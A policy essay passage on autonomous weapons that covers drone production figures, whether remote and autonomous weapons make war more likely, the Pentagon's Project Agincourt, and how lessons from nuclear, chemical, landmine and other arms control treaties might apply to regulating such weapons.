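Factories already make millions of drones, although people still pilot most military ones. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the Ukrainian president's claim and his target of 20 million. Analysts give much lower figures in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*. The table also includes a January plan from Online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026* and an estimate of Russian output from the French version of the TechRadar article, *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*.

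| Country and year | Drones a year | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2025 | About 4 million | Independent analysts |
| Ukraine, 2026 | 5–6 million | Independent analysts |
| Ukraine, 2026 | More than 7 million | Defence ministry, as a plan |
| Ukraine, 2026 | 10 million | President Zelensky |
| Russia | 1.2–1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence |
| China | About 2 million, mostly civilian | A typical estimate |

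Ukrainian officials are asking allies to pay for more production, so they have a reason to give high figures, and some may be reporting factory capacity rather than actual output. Even the analysts' lower figure for 2026 is almost 14,000 drones a day.

Drone prices vary widely. The American Switchblade 600 costs roughly $100,000, far more than the smaller drones used in Ukraine, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. In Fox News' *Army pushes battlefield AI as counter-drone fight takes center stage*, General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, used a $5,000 drone as his example. For $1 million, an attacker could buy ten Switchblades or 200 of the $5,000 drones. George wanted interceptors that cost $2,000 to $4,000. But if a $4,000 interceptor hits half the time, the defender spends an average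 of $8,000 to destroy each $5,000 drone.

### What armed groups have done so far

Armed groups have used drones for years. Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan now use larger drones. People have steered these drones, or at least chosen their targets.

The best-known possible use of an autonomous weapon in a civil war is still the disputed case of the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020. The drone is about the size of a dinner plate, flies at 90 miles an hour and carries three pounds of explosive. The internationally recognised government used it with Turkish support, so this is not a clear case of an armed group acquiring an autonomous weapon. Russell points out that a complete UN arms embargo was in force at the time. The case is therefore better evidence that weapons get past embargoes than that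 militias have autonomous weapons.

Armed groups may also have had little need for autonomy. Someone planning a single assassination can fly a drone by hand using video goggles. Autonomy becomes useful if bodyguards jam the radio link, or if the attacker wants to strike many people at once or be far away when the drones take off. Demand for autonomy will probably grow as jammers become common.

### Does risking fewer soldiers make war easier to start?

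Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that autonomous weapons will make war more likely even if governments obey the law. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons follow basic military ethics and harm no more civilians than conventional war does. A leader who sends machines still loses fewer soldiers and so faces less anger at home, which makes it easier to invade a weak country. It also makes small clashes between equal powers more tempting, and some of those could grow into larger wars. Improving the weapons makes this problem worse. A country that can't kill the invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead.

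Russell thinks wars end when one or both sides can no longer bear the death and destruction. He therefore rejects some people's hope that robots will fight each other and leave humans alone, replying that if this worked, "we could also settle wars by playing tiddlywinks". A leader might start a war expecting to lose only machines and then find that destroying them doesn't end it.

Most of the evidence about this threshold comes from remotely piloted drones. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews studies in which American presidents, security officials and members of the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke's 2018 book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, starts from the critics' claim that drones make leaders too willing to authorise wars.

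*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) identifies a problem with this kind of survey. People who read that a president has chosen drones may assume that the area is too dangerous for troops, and so imagine a different mission. In the paper's three experiments, respondents believed that the weather had determined the choice, and support for drone strikes was then no different from support for sending ground troops. This weakens the argument that voters will back a war more readily if machines fight it. It is weaker evidence about leaders, who may fear losing support later, when soldiers start to die.

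Lin-Greenberg's own experiment concerns what happens after a confrontation has begun. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three had lost a crewed plane and the four people on board. All three crewed-plane teams proposed military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If exactly three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be the three crewed-plane teams was 1 in 35, or about 3%.

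Seven teams is a very small sample, but real incidents fit the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In 2019, Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said having somebody on board would have made "a big, big difference".

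In a later book, *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. If drones doubled the number of confrontations, the total number of wars would fall only if each confrontation became less than half as likely to turn into a war. Nobody knows the real figures. Governments also react more calmly when they have lost a machine, but they have no particular reason to do so when a drone kills their soldiers.

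All of this evidence is about taking people out of the aircraft, which remotely piloted drones already do. Autonomy also removes the operator, who was usually safe already, so it may not do much more to reduce the casualties a country risks by starting a war. But it could allow attacks on a scale that would otherwise need thousands of pilots, or let a government blame a deliberate attack on a malfunction. Jungherr and colleagues found that removing human oversight reduced public support more for lethal uses of military AI than for non-lethal ones, so a leader might lose some of the popularity gained by keeping soldiers at home.

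The effect probably also varies by government. Russia invaded Ukraine with a large army and has accepted huge losses, so the prospect of dead soldiers didn't restrain its leaders much. The weapons might make more difference in a country where voters can punish a leader for casualties.

### Could the weapons prevent a war?

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that these weapons can make a leader less willing to attack if he expects the other side to have enough of them. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, wrote in 2025 that the modern arms race is about millions of cheap drones and that the "one who can ramp up production faster will secure peace", as Censor.NET reported in *Sybiha*.

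Ukraine's experience shows that drones can help a smaller country hold off a larger one. A deputy defence minister quoted by Online.ua called them the basis of the country's "asymmetric defense", meaning that Ukraine doesn't try to match Russia tank for tank. Drones let Ukrainian forces attack within a zone up to 20 kilometres deep, which the ministry wants to extend to 100 kilometres.

But Ukraine's use of drones to hold off an invasion doesn't show that drones deter one. Ukraine built most of its drones after Russia had invaded, and the war has continued. People there still choose the targets, so Ukraine's experience also supports having many drones more than it supports removing people from the decision to attack.

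Taiwan is the other usual example. American officials have warned that China could try to seize the island as early as 2027, according to Newsmax, and they hope that large numbers of autonomous weapons could overwhelm enemy defences while putting fewer Americans at risk. The case for autonomy is stronger there because China would probably jam satellite navigation and communications. A Pentagon analysis found that such jamming would leave many of the systems the Pentagon had bought vulnerable. The distances are also much greater than in eastern Ukraine, and some of the robot boats were poorly suited to long missions. Sybiha wrote that peace belongs to whoever can make drones faster. If so, Taiwan is at a disadvantage, since China has far more factories.

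Deterrence also requires the weapons to help defenders more than attackers, and Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities show that they can help both.

The argument that a country's restraint doesn't bind its rivals is harder to answer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that if an aggressive power built autonomous forces that nothing else could stop, not even nuclear deterrence, other countries might have to build their own, but they consider this far from certain. In the meantime, a country that gives up fully autonomous weapons can still build large numbers of semi-autonomous ones, so its restraint may weaken it less than it seems.

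Governments may also buy too many weapons because they can't tell how good their rivals' weapons are. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that this uncertainty encourages an arms race before the weapons have proved effective. They also worry that governments will look for wars in which to test the weapons.

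### Project Agincourt

The United States tried to build an autonomous force quickly through the Replicator programme, which began in 2023 and was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous drones and boats by August 2025. It fell short, partly because of manufacturing delays and unreliable hardware. In field exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate the machines, according to Newsmax.

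Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 as a one-year effort to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. He named it after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army with longbows defeated a French one in armour. As Vincent notes, Hegseth didn't mention that France eventually won the war, which is a good reason to be cautious about relying on a new weapon.

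Owen West, a former marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the plan as bringing soldiers, engineers and companies together and moving money and decisions closer to front-line units. According to the National Law Review, the Army has its own list of systems whose delivery it wants to speed up by the 2028 fiscal year, including autonomous artillery and combat vehicles.

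President Trump can create the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Congress may also have to pass a law to give it the independent budget Hegseth wants. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with less power over purchasing. Vincent reports that the project's leaders plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. They say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

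West and Strasiser wrote in an October letter that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Buying only what works is sensible given Replicator's failures, but judging weapons by combat performance comes uncomfortably close to the worry about testing weapons in wars. Still, using a new drone in a war already under way is different from starting a war to try it out. Ukraine already offers its allies combat tests of their weapons, according to TechRadar.

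The command's weapons may be less independent than its name suggests. The memo of 30 November describes the command's mission as building cheap "unmanned capabilities", which could include drones that people fly. The plans show the Pentagon intends to field many more machines, but not how many will choose their own targets.

### What China and Russia are building

Outsiders know less about the Chinese and Russian programmes. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues' 2024 paper, both countries had set 2028–2030 as the time for major automation of their forces to begin. Their 2025 paper lists AI-enabled military systems using public information from 2019 to 2024. It counts four Russian systems as deployed:

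- the Lancet
- the Geran-2, another loitering munition
- the Uran-9, an armed ground vehicle
- the Abzats, an anti-drone vehicle

The three Chinese entries are a drone carrier, a patrol ship and a command program that uses a language model. China had demonstrated all three but deployed none. The United States has twelve entries, four of them deployed.

This list is incomplete, and the United States publishes far more about its weapons than China does, so the list can't show who is ahead. Some entries are software that only advises commanders, and a manufacturer's claim that a weapon uses AI doesn't establish that it selects targets by itself. But the Russian entries make it hard to argue that American restraint alone would keep these systems off the battlefield.

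### Will AI research become a military secret?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) also predict damage to AI research. They argue that once armies depend on machine learning, governments will treat advances in it as military secrets. A government that is ahead will try to stay ahead by restricting exports, checking publications and limiting where scientists may travel or study. They also expect universities to move towards topics that defence ministries pay for, and companies to come under pressure to take military contracts.

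Early in the Cold War, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under a policy meant to protect American knowledge. He went on to lead China's rocket programme, so the policy ended up helping a rival.

China already comes closest to what they describe. Its government's policy of "military-civil fusion" brings civilian institutions into weapons work. By one estimate, 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were researching uncrewed undersea vehicles by 2021. The United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for helping to develop AI weapons.

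Elsewhere the prediction has come true only in part. The United States had already restricted chip exports and barred some Chinese researchers by 2024, so neither counts as a successful forecast. In 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, assessing their own work, wrote that similar limits on software and algorithms were "likely to follow", which was still a prediction. The chip controls are also weak evidence for their theory because, as they point out, autonomous weapons don't need those chips. The controls probably have more to do with large AI models than with drones.

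The pressure on companies has more clearly increased. Trump's June order to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic are examples. Project Agincourt would draw engineers in further, though many of the companies involved are eager for the work.

The evidence about Western universities is much thinner. No Western government appears to have placed general limits on publishing academic AI research because of autonomous weapons. The 2025 paper is an openly published collaboration between Harvard researchers and a strategist at the US Army War College. Testing the prediction properly would require tracking how much AI research defence ministries fund, how many papers governments hold back, and how often American and Chinese scientists still co-author papers. Any decline in openness could also have causes unrelated to war, since companies keep their methods secret from competitors.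 Simmons-Edler and colleagues were looking up to ten years ahead, so two years is too soon to say they were wrong.

If they are right about how easily the weapons spread, secrecy would do little to stop it, because the basic methods are already public. They would instead leave general research open and regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets. This seems reasonable, since labelled images of enemy vehicles have few civilian uses. But these rules would help much less against an attacker who only needs software that can find a person.

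## Could autonomous weapons be regulated as nuclear weapons have been?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Some of the methods governments have used to keep nuclear weapons scarce depend on physical properties of plutonium and uranium that software does not share. Other methods require only that two rivals fear the same accident, and these are easier to apply to autonomous weapons.

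### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All five had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire one. In return they can get help with nuclear power and other peaceful uses, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

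The countries with nuclear technology could offer to share it with those that gave up nuclear weapons because they had reactors, fuel and expertise that others wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. A government that offered AI to countries willing to give up autonomous weapons would mostly be offering them things they can download. Negotiators would also struggle to decide who may keep the weapons. Only five countries had tested a nuclear bomb by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, but dozens of armed forces already have missile defences that count as autonomous weapons.

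Many countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not kept their promise to disarm. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Countries that feel cheated by this treaty are unlikely to want one for autonomous weapons that also divides its members into two classes.

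### Why inspectors can count plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. The material's scarcity helps inspectors, since making it takes either an enrichment plant or both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. They can also trace it, because it gives off radiation and leaves particles that they can pick up with a swab, and they can measure how much there is by weighing it.

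The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspections on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert that much unnoticed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections if it did the same. The agency is short of money, so the choice is partly political.

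Inspectors compare a plant's records with the nuclear material they find there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships out 850 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If inspectors find 341 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than a significant quantity. But if the plant can measure its deliveries only to within 1%, the 9 kg may be a measurement error. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

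How often inspectors need to visit also depends on how quickly a country could turn its nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table gives the IAEA's estimates and adds a drone for comparison.

| Starting point | Time to convert it |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
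| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |
| Semi-autonomous drone that can already recognise targets | As long as it takes to change a setting or install new software |

The last row follows from an argument by Gubrud and Altmann (2013) in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scientists who oppose autonomous weapons. If a weapon can already find, track and rank targets and needs a person only to approve an attack, making it autonomous may be as simple as changing a software setting. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no such setting, and they expect armies to refuse an inspection thorough enough to try. Even if inspectors found that every drone waited for an operator's approval, the software could be changed the next day.

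A 1987 nuclear arms treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can tell drones apart by their software. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but they don't yet have a test that experts in rival countries would all accept.

The IAEA also inspects only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It has never had the power to inspect the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China, which would be among the most important countries to inspect for autonomous weapons.

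### Test bans

A 1963 treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would also prohibit underground tests, but it has never come into force because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway, and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. Stuart Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that he spent more than a decade working on verification for that treaty.

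A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a drone test gives off no comparable signal. A satellite might photograph a drone hitting a target on a test range without showing whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. The absence of a radio link would not prove that the drone was autonomous, since operators in Ukraine steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable. Developers can also run many of their tests in simulation.

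Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a government would find hard to hide on a large scale. This is plausible for a fleet of robot warships or a swarm that has to practise together, but less so for small drones during a war, when an army can test new software in combat and outsiders cannot distinguish the test from an ordinary attack.

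### Limits on warheads and launchers

From 2011, the New START treaty governed the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases at short notice, choose a missile and count its warheads. Satellites also helped monitor compliance, because silos, submarines and bombers are large.

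The treaty was in trouble long before it ended. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In its report for 2024, the United States could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

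New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States didn't reply. The two countries now have no legally binding limits on their nuclear arsenals. They have also lost the treaty's exchanges of information and the commission where they discussed problems. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, fears this loss will encourage each side to plan for the worst.

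Trump says he is discussing nuclear cuts with Russia and China, according to Kommersant's *Трамп*. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early three-way disarmament talks, according to *Рябков* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections continue, but they don't limit how many warheads the United States or Russia deploys.

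Even a treaty like New START in its best years would not suit small drones. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If Ukraine makes 5 million drones in 2026, the lower of the analysts' estimates, it will take less than three hours to make 1,550 of them. A country that hid 1% of that output would have 50,000 drones that inspectors didn't know about.

Numerical limits make more sense for large machines. Satellites and inspectors could count robot submarines, warships and fighter aircraft, and a few hidden ones would matter less. The limit would have to cover every uncrewed vessel or aircraft of a given type, because inspectors couldn't tell which ones choose their own targets. Governments might accept such a limit on machines they have hardly begun to build, but they would probably refuse it for drones they already depend on.

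### Locks and hotlines

Some nuclear safeguards don't require a country to show its weapons to an enemy. Many American nuclear weapons have locks that open only with a code, and the armed forces require at least two people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon. A lock protects a country from its own accidents and rogue officers whether or not its rival has one, so governments have a reason to install locks without a treaty. Washington and Moscow also set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

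Code locks and two-person rules guard nuclear weapons, and armies could copy both for autonomous weapons fairly cheaply. A loitering munition could stay inert until a commander enters a code that is valid for one area and one hour. A missile battery could require two officers to agree before it switches to automatic fire. The main difficulty would be discipline, since troops under attack may leave the weapons unlocked or share the codes.

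The policy researcher Chris Meserole warns that if one country's AI system caused an accident and another country took it for an attack, they would find it very hard to calm the crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 paper by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, discusses this warning and adds that governments normally clear up such incidents by presenting evidence. A hotline isn't useful to a government that doesn't know why its weapon fired, because that government can't give a convincing explanation or promise that the weapon won't fire again.

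Countries have reason to agree on some rules before an accident. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. Rivals could similarly agree how far robot vessels must stay from crewed ships. Each navy could check the other's compliance by watching where its vessels went, without knowing anything about their software.

### What the comparison still has to offer

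McNamara (2024) reports in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that some experts think comparisons with nuclear arms control help people understand competition in AI, while others find them an irrelevant distraction. The best-known case for the comparison comes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who is more interested in how governments came to restrain themselves than in inspection methods. In *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control for the Responsible Governance*, Maas (2018) uses the nuclear record to argue against the common beliefs that AI arms races are inevitable and that governments ignore calls for restraint that conflict with their interests. He thinks that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and that a small community of experts can get arms control started.

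Kennedy's forecast that many more countries would have nuclear weapons proved wrong, which supports the claim about norms. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped make that choice normal. But American allies also had the protection of American nuclear weapons, and a bomb programme is expensive and hard to hide. A norm against autonomous weapons would have to work without most of these advantages.

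Experts have contributed to arms control before. From 1957 the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about biological weapons. Stuart Russell says they explained that such weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. President Richard Nixon became convinced that biological weapons would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start negotiations on what became the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell made much the same argument about autonomous weapons to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, but did not persuade the Americans or the British. Nixon had less to lose by renouncing biological weapons, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and its generals doubted the military value of germs.

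In a later, less optimistic article, Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that arise when the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, even if no single part is defective. He concludes that assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate, because the person in control may not understand the failure in time. On this view, a treaty that required an operator for every weapon would still leave considerable risk.

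Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control, as physicists once did. They choose the nuclear comparison mainly because the stakes are similar and because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on checks they could both trust. They also cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. AI is digital and needs much less physical infrastructure. It also changes so fast that a treaty may cover outdated technology by the time negotiators finish it.

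The two researchers concede that it may be too early for binding limits. They favour starting with confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other about their research and plans. They also propose research on tools for inspecting military AI, on ways for rivals' AI systems to cooperate, and on how to notice when people are gradually losing control.

One of the paper's more specific proposals is to monitor the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. It suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that military systems that use more computing power carry more risk. This may hold for large models that advise commanders, but it is much less likely to hold for drones, whose software needs far less computing power. The paper focuses mainly on the risks of large AI models in military command, so its proposals fit those models better than cheap quadcopters.

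### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving that a weapon *can't* act autonomously. They proposed that a country should instead be able to prove, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. Their system would cover remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, and would work roughly like this:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. The control console saves what the operator saw, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The record could include video of the operator's hands on the controls.
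2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine, stores a hash of the record along with the time. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires. The order must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes. The army keeps the records themselves.
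5. If there is good evidence that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks for the record and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The method works because changing even one bit of a file produces a completely different hash. With a common modern type of hash, forging a record that matches the stored hash would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Inspectors also can't work out the record from its hash, so the army doesn't have to reveal its tactics unless there is an inquiry.

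A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the console made it, not that the record was true. An army could program the console to issue orders by itself using an officer's codes, and AI can now generate video of hands on controls far more convincingly than it could in 2013. The stored times would also show how many attacks an army had made and when, so the database would be more useful to a spy than Gubrud and Altmann suggest. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds, like the one who described Lavender, would still produce a valid record.

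Gubrud and Altmann proposed a separate rule to address hasty approval. A commander would need enough information to judge the attack without relying on the machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. This is stricter than anything in American policy, and it would prohibit many attacks that armies now plan using target-recognition software. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt supervised defences against missiles and shells.

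A country could also build weapons without glass boxes and keep them for a major war. Gubrud and Altmann answer in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and foreign intelligence should reveal any secret programme large enough to be a strategic threat. That may be right for long programmes in peacetime, but software for making existing drones autonomous could sit unused on a server until the war began. The proposal is still useful for a country that obeys the rules and wants to prove it, for example after an enemy accuses it of a massacre with autonomous weapons.

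### Limits on size and range

Another approach is to regulate physical properties that inspectors can measure, such as size or weight. In 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house near Boston. Russell, who was there, recalls that they discussed requiring a minimum weight and explosive charge. These limits would rule out the small anti-personnel drones he fears most while letting the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft.

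The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russell thinks the ban has held, at least approximately.

If a treaty required every autonomous weapon to weigh at least 10 kg, a million of them would weigh at least 10,000 tonnes. A standard shipping container carries about 28 tonnes, so an attacker would need around 360 containers instead of the one Russell imagined. The attack would still be possible, but much harder to organise unnoticed.

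With a minimum weight, investigators would still have to identify autonomy, unless the treaty banned every small armed drone, including those that people fly. Ukraine would never agree to that while it depends on them. But if investigators captured a 2 kg drone, they could establish that it was too light and would then only need to determine whether it had chosen its own target. Russell also worries that a limit on size would amount to accepting that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would press for lower limits, and that a black market would appear.

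Governments could also limit the range of autonomous weapons. The 1987 treaty that banned the SS-20 covered all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and it eliminated almost 2,700 of them before it collapsed in 2019. Engineers can estimate a drone's range from its size, engine and fuel. A limit would keep autonomous weapons near the front, away from distant cities, but it would not protect towns close to the fighting.

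### How earlier weapons bans have worked

Many arms control agreements don't provide for inspectors. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, classified 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan and colleagues conclude that rivals accept inspection only when both feel highly vulnerable and still have some trust in each other. They did the work at a two-day event. They also didn't measure whether countries obeyed the agreements, so their figures don't show that agreements without oversight fail.

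| Ban | Who checks | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Nobody | The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret programme |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Nobody | Apparently no use in battle |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | International inspectors | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Members report on themselves, and campaigners watch them | Members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined |
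| Cluster munitions (2008) | Members report on themselves, and campaigners watch them | More than 100 countries joined, but Russia and Ukraine, which did not, have used them |

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. Toby Walsh, who helped publish the 2015 open letter, wrote in The Conversation that China and the United States had developed such lasers before the ban, and that nobody was using them on any battlefield. But armies gave up very little, because the ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

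*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes such differences to how governments weigh a weapon's usefulness against how horrible it seems, and to whether a ban is feasible. The Center for a New American Security considers the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons the best illustration. Most governments have banned chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive nuclear weapons because they value them so highly. Autonomous weapons are more useful than blinding lasers, so the success of the laser ban is probably weak evidence of how a ban on autonomous weapons would fare.

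The chemical weapons ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, not only those on a list, so a waterworks may keep chlorine but an army may not attack with it. A treaty could treat recognition software, which also has civilian uses, the same way. It would be harder to verify, though, because chemical inspectors can take samples, while software inspectors couldn't tell from the code how its owner intends to use it.

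The ban on biological weapons is the closest precedent for verifying limits on autonomous weapons, and it is discouraging because it has no inspections. Negotiators tried to add them but failed in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of inspections on three things that are also true of AI: the work involves many private companies as well as governments, researchers around the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses.

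The landmine ban is the closest overall precedent for regulating autonomous weapons, especially those that target people. Mines are cheap, useful and easy to make, and they kill without anyone choosing the victim. The treaty also makes a distinction much like the one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It bans mines that the victim sets off but allows soldiers to keep the same devices and detonate them remotely after seeing who is there. A soldier can add a tripwire to some of these devices in minutes, much as a programmer can remove a drone's need for human approval. Members accepted the rule even though no inspectors look for tripwires. They rely on their own criminal laws, their reports to each other, and a network of campaigners that Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaty's respected, unofficial verifier.

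The landmine treaty also suggests how a treaty on autonomous weapons might fare. Walsh counted 46 million mines destroyed by 2015, and the stigma against mines has influenced some countries that never joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. If countries that feel threatened want mines back, they would probably want autonomous drones even more. Campaigners against mines could also point to decades of maimed civilians, and nobody yet has comparable evidence about autonomous weapons.

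Wan and colleagues recommend the process that produced the cluster munitions ban. The ban's supporters left the UN forum where any country could block a decision. They agreed on a goal and a deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. Bode (2023) also thinks regulation may depend on some governments leading a process outside that forum. A treaty made this way would not bind the armies furthest ahead in autonomous weapons, but Wan and colleagues expect its standards to spread.

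### Human control of nuclear launches

One agreement deals directly with both AI and nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not define control or include a way to check it. Neither president gave up much, since a leader has little reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission.

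Requiring human control of the launch decision does not ensure that the information behind it is accurate. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and investigators later found that satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. A president with ten minutes to decide might trust an AI system that made the same mistake. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) finds that governments have concentrated on human control of nuclear decisions, and that no dedicated set of rules covers the other risks of AI in nuclear forces.

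The American side of the promise has some support in law. The defence act for 2025 states that AI must not compromise the principle of keeping a human in the loop when the United States uses nuclear weapons. In September 2026 two Democrats in Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked Trump to get Xi to commit China to the same principle, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*. Their request suggests they did not think the 2024 statement was enough.

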